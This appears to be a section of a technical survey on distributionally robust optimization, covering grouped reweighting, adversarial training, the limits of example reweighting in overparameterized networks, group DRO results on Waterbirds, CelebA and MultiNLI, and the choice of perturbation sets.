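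Hu and colleagues trace the problem to letting the adversary reweight every example separately. They instead sort the examples into groups, such as classes, and let the adversary change only each group's share of the data. They tested linear classifiers with a KL radius of 0.5, averaging over 50 random splits of each dataset. In the table, "shifted error" is the error rate after the most harmful permitted change in the class shares.

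| Dataset | Ordinary error, ERM | Ordinary error, free reweighting | Ordinary error, grouped | Shifted error, ERM | Shifted error, free reweighting | Shifted error, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

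Free reweighting helped slightly on one of these datasets and hurt on two. Grouped reweighting greatly reduced the shifted error on Adult and Letter, though it raised the ordinary error by three to five points, and it did not help on Satimage. The two versions of DRO use the same rule, divergence and radius, and differ only in the grouping, which the user has to supply.

### DRO as ordinary training on a mixture

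Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, connect DRO with ordinary training more generally. They prove that if the ambiguity set contains finitely many distributions and the expected loss under each is differentiable, every local minimum of the DRO problem is a stationary point of the expected loss under some mixture of these distributions. If no mixture had a zero gradient there, some small change to the parameters would lower the loss under every distribution. That change would also lower the worst loss, so the point could not be a local minimum.

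Infinite sets require further conditions, mainly that one bounded region contains almost all the probability of every distribution. Images satisfy this condition because their pixel values are bounded.

If the loss is convex in the parameters, every stationary point is a minimum, so a DRO solution minimises the ordinary loss on the right mixture. This can fail for neural networks. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter w and two losses, tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a tiny quadratic term. The higher of the two losses is lowest at w = 0, where both are 0.76. But the average loss is also 0.76 at w = 0 and only 0.48 at w = 1. The DRO solution is therefore a peak of the average loss, and ordinary training on the mixture would move away from it. Słowik and Bottou suspect that such cases are rare in very large networks, but don't prove it.

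They also prove that, conversely, any local minimum of ordinary training on a mixture is a local minimum of a DRO problem that subtracts a suitable constant from the loss under each distribution. These calibration constants allow for some distributions being harder than others. Their values can determine the outcome, but the common formula doesn't include them.

For adversarial training, the theorem implies that the robust network is a stationary point of ordinary training on some distribution of altered images. A worst-case method can thus correspond, at least locally, to a set containing only that distribution. But the distribution depends on the network and the permitted attacks, so finding it generally requires solving the adversarial problem first.

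### Training does not fully solve the stated problem

In adversarial training, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and with gradient masking the approximation can be very poor. Cross-entropy loss is also the wrong quantity to maximize, because an attacker wants a wrong answer. With three classes, an attack might leave the right class with a probability of 0.45 and each wrong class with 0.275. The loss is 0.80, but the answer is still right. Another attack might give the right class 0.48 and one wrong class 0.49, which makes the answer wrong even though the loss is only 0.73. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) argues for treating adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker's objective is not simply the opposite of the defender's.

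Taking a maximum also makes the loss less smooth. Suppose the first weight in the running example stays at 2 while the second, w₂, varies. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1, the margin is

2 + w₂ − 0.1(2 + |w₂|)

The margin rises by 1.1 per unit of w₂ when w₂ is negative and by 0.9 when it is positive. Without the attack, it rises by 1 everywhere.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, connect this kink with poor generalisation. They use uniform stability, which limits how much the expected loss on any example can change when one of the n training examples is replaced. The same limit applies to the expected gap between training and test loss. For T updates of stochastic gradient descent, the known bounds are of order

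- Tᵠ/n for ordinary training
- Tᵠε + Tᵠ/n for adversarial training with attacks of size ε

where the exponent φ is between 0 and 1. More data reduce Tᵠ/n but not Tᵠε, which keeps growing as training continues. This is consistent with robust overfitting, but it doesn't prove the cause, because an upper bound can grow even if the actual gap doesn't.

Their remedy changes the algorithm but keeps the same global solutions. It trains the weights w with a penalty on their squared distance from a second set of weights u, then moves u part of the way towards w, and repeats. This removes Tᵠε from the bound, and it reduced robust overfitting in the experiments. Two algorithms for the same objective can therefore produce networks with different robust accuracy, which the common formula doesn't capture.

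Matching the training objective to the test conditions may not be best either. When Jacobson and colleagues tested networks with weight noise of σ = 0.07, training with the same noise gave 59.4% accuracy, while training with σ = 0.08 gave 61.4%.

### Reweighting in networks that fit every example

Large networks can often fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero however the examples are weighted, so the objective no longer determines which of the many perfectly fitting networks training produces.

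Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The class weights strongly affected the predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes over the data this effect had largely disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each model's answer was a majority vote of nine networks. An ℓ2 penalty on the network's parameters restored part of the effect of reweighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading effect on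 CIFAR-10.

#### The main theorem

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers any method that takes gradient steps on a weighted loss, whether the example weights are fixed or change during training. This includes ERM and most forms of DRO that only reweight examples. The paper's simplest theorem is for a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than examples, and linearly independent inputs, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Every gradient step adds a combination of the inputs to the parameters, and because the inputs are linearly independent, only one total combination fits all the labels. All methods that start from the same point and reach zero training loss therefore end at the same model.

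Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels +1 and −1, and training starts with all parameters at zero. Training can reach only parameters of the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1), which fit both labels only if a = 1 and b = −1. The final parameters are therefore (1, −1, 0), even if the first example counts a hundred times as much as the second.

Training reaches zero loss if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight converges to a positive value. Under similar conditions, the result extends to very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss. The difference between their predictions and those of ERM shrinks to zero as the width grows. For linear classifiers trained with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin, regardless of the example weights.

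Zhai and colleagues also prove that an ℓ2 penalty makes little difference in wide networks unless it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. They illustrate this with a linear model trained on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM and two reweighting methods reached the same parameters with no penalty or a mild one, but different parameters with a strong one.

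The theorem requires every example's weight to stay positive, and some outlier penalties don't meet this condition. Rockafellian relaxation can reduce an example's weight to zero, so the network need not fit that example. An optimistic exponential tilt always leaves some weight on every example, so it could lose its effect if the network eventually fits every label. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial training or label smoothing, because they change the inputs or targets that the model has to fit.

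#### Group DRO in practice

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on three datasets. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds in front of water or land, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The CelebA task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, where blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

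| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the usual regularisation, the networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples even in the worst group. Group DRO then made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly overall, although group DRO led by 17 points on Waterbirds. The theorem doesn't rule out this gap, since it describes very wide networks after unlimited training. Group DRO helped much more when regularisation or early stopping prevented a perfect fit, but a strong ℓ2 penalty didn't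 help on MultiNLI.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) use a simplified model to show that early stopping works because reweighting changes the order in which a network learns. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, ordinary training learns to tell the common classes apart about √R times sooner than the rare ones. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its size makes the speeds equal but doesn't change the final model. They also trained a network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, the network had improved on all four by step 70.

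Early stopping isn't a general solution, however. Zhai and colleagues point to tests on real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping. The theorem also doesn't cover smaller models, such as those in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which studies reweighting when only a network's last layer is retrained and the number of parameters is close to the number of examples.

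Changing the loss function can also make the final model depend on the example weights. Zhai and colleagues describe a result for linear classifiers in which this happens when the loss falls more slowly than the logistic loss at large margins. Słowik and Bottou suggest treating regularisation as data augmentation, which replaces each example with a distribution around it. If a network can't fit all these altered examples, the losses stay above zero and reweighting still has an effect. Noise injection could therefore make a reweighting method effective where it would otherwise do nothing.

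### The choice of perturbation set

The formula doesn't determine which changes to the data the ambiguity set should contain. For image classifiers, the usual choice is an ℓ∞ ball, which leaves out many harmless changes. Brightening a photograph by 30 levels out of 255 changes each pixel by almost four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 levels. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels almost white, a change close to 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include that shift would also contain almost every other image, including pictures of different digits.

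Słowik and Bottou describe the same dilemma for attacks. A network trained against a narrow set of alterations may still fail on altered images that look identical to the originals. A broad set may include changes that people would notice, and these can dominate the worst case unless calibration constants allow for their difficulty. Słowik and Bottou conclude that DRO "merely displaces" the problem into the choice of the set and the constants. With a few groups of examples, a user can train a separate model on each group and use the best loss it reaches as that group's constant. A user can't do this for the infinitely many ways of altering an image.

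Robey's thesis replaces the norm ball with a model of natural variation, a function G that turns an image x into a version of it under different conditions, such as different weather or lighting. Training then searches over the settings δ of this function:

minimise over θ: the average over examples of max ℓ(θ; G(x, δ), y)

This objective fits the common formula, with an ambiguity set that contains every distribution G can produce from the training data. A large change in pixel values, such as a shift in brightness, can then be a small change in δ. But training makes the network robust only to the kinds of variation that G reproduces, so someone has to decide which kinds matter and, if G is learned, collect images that show them.
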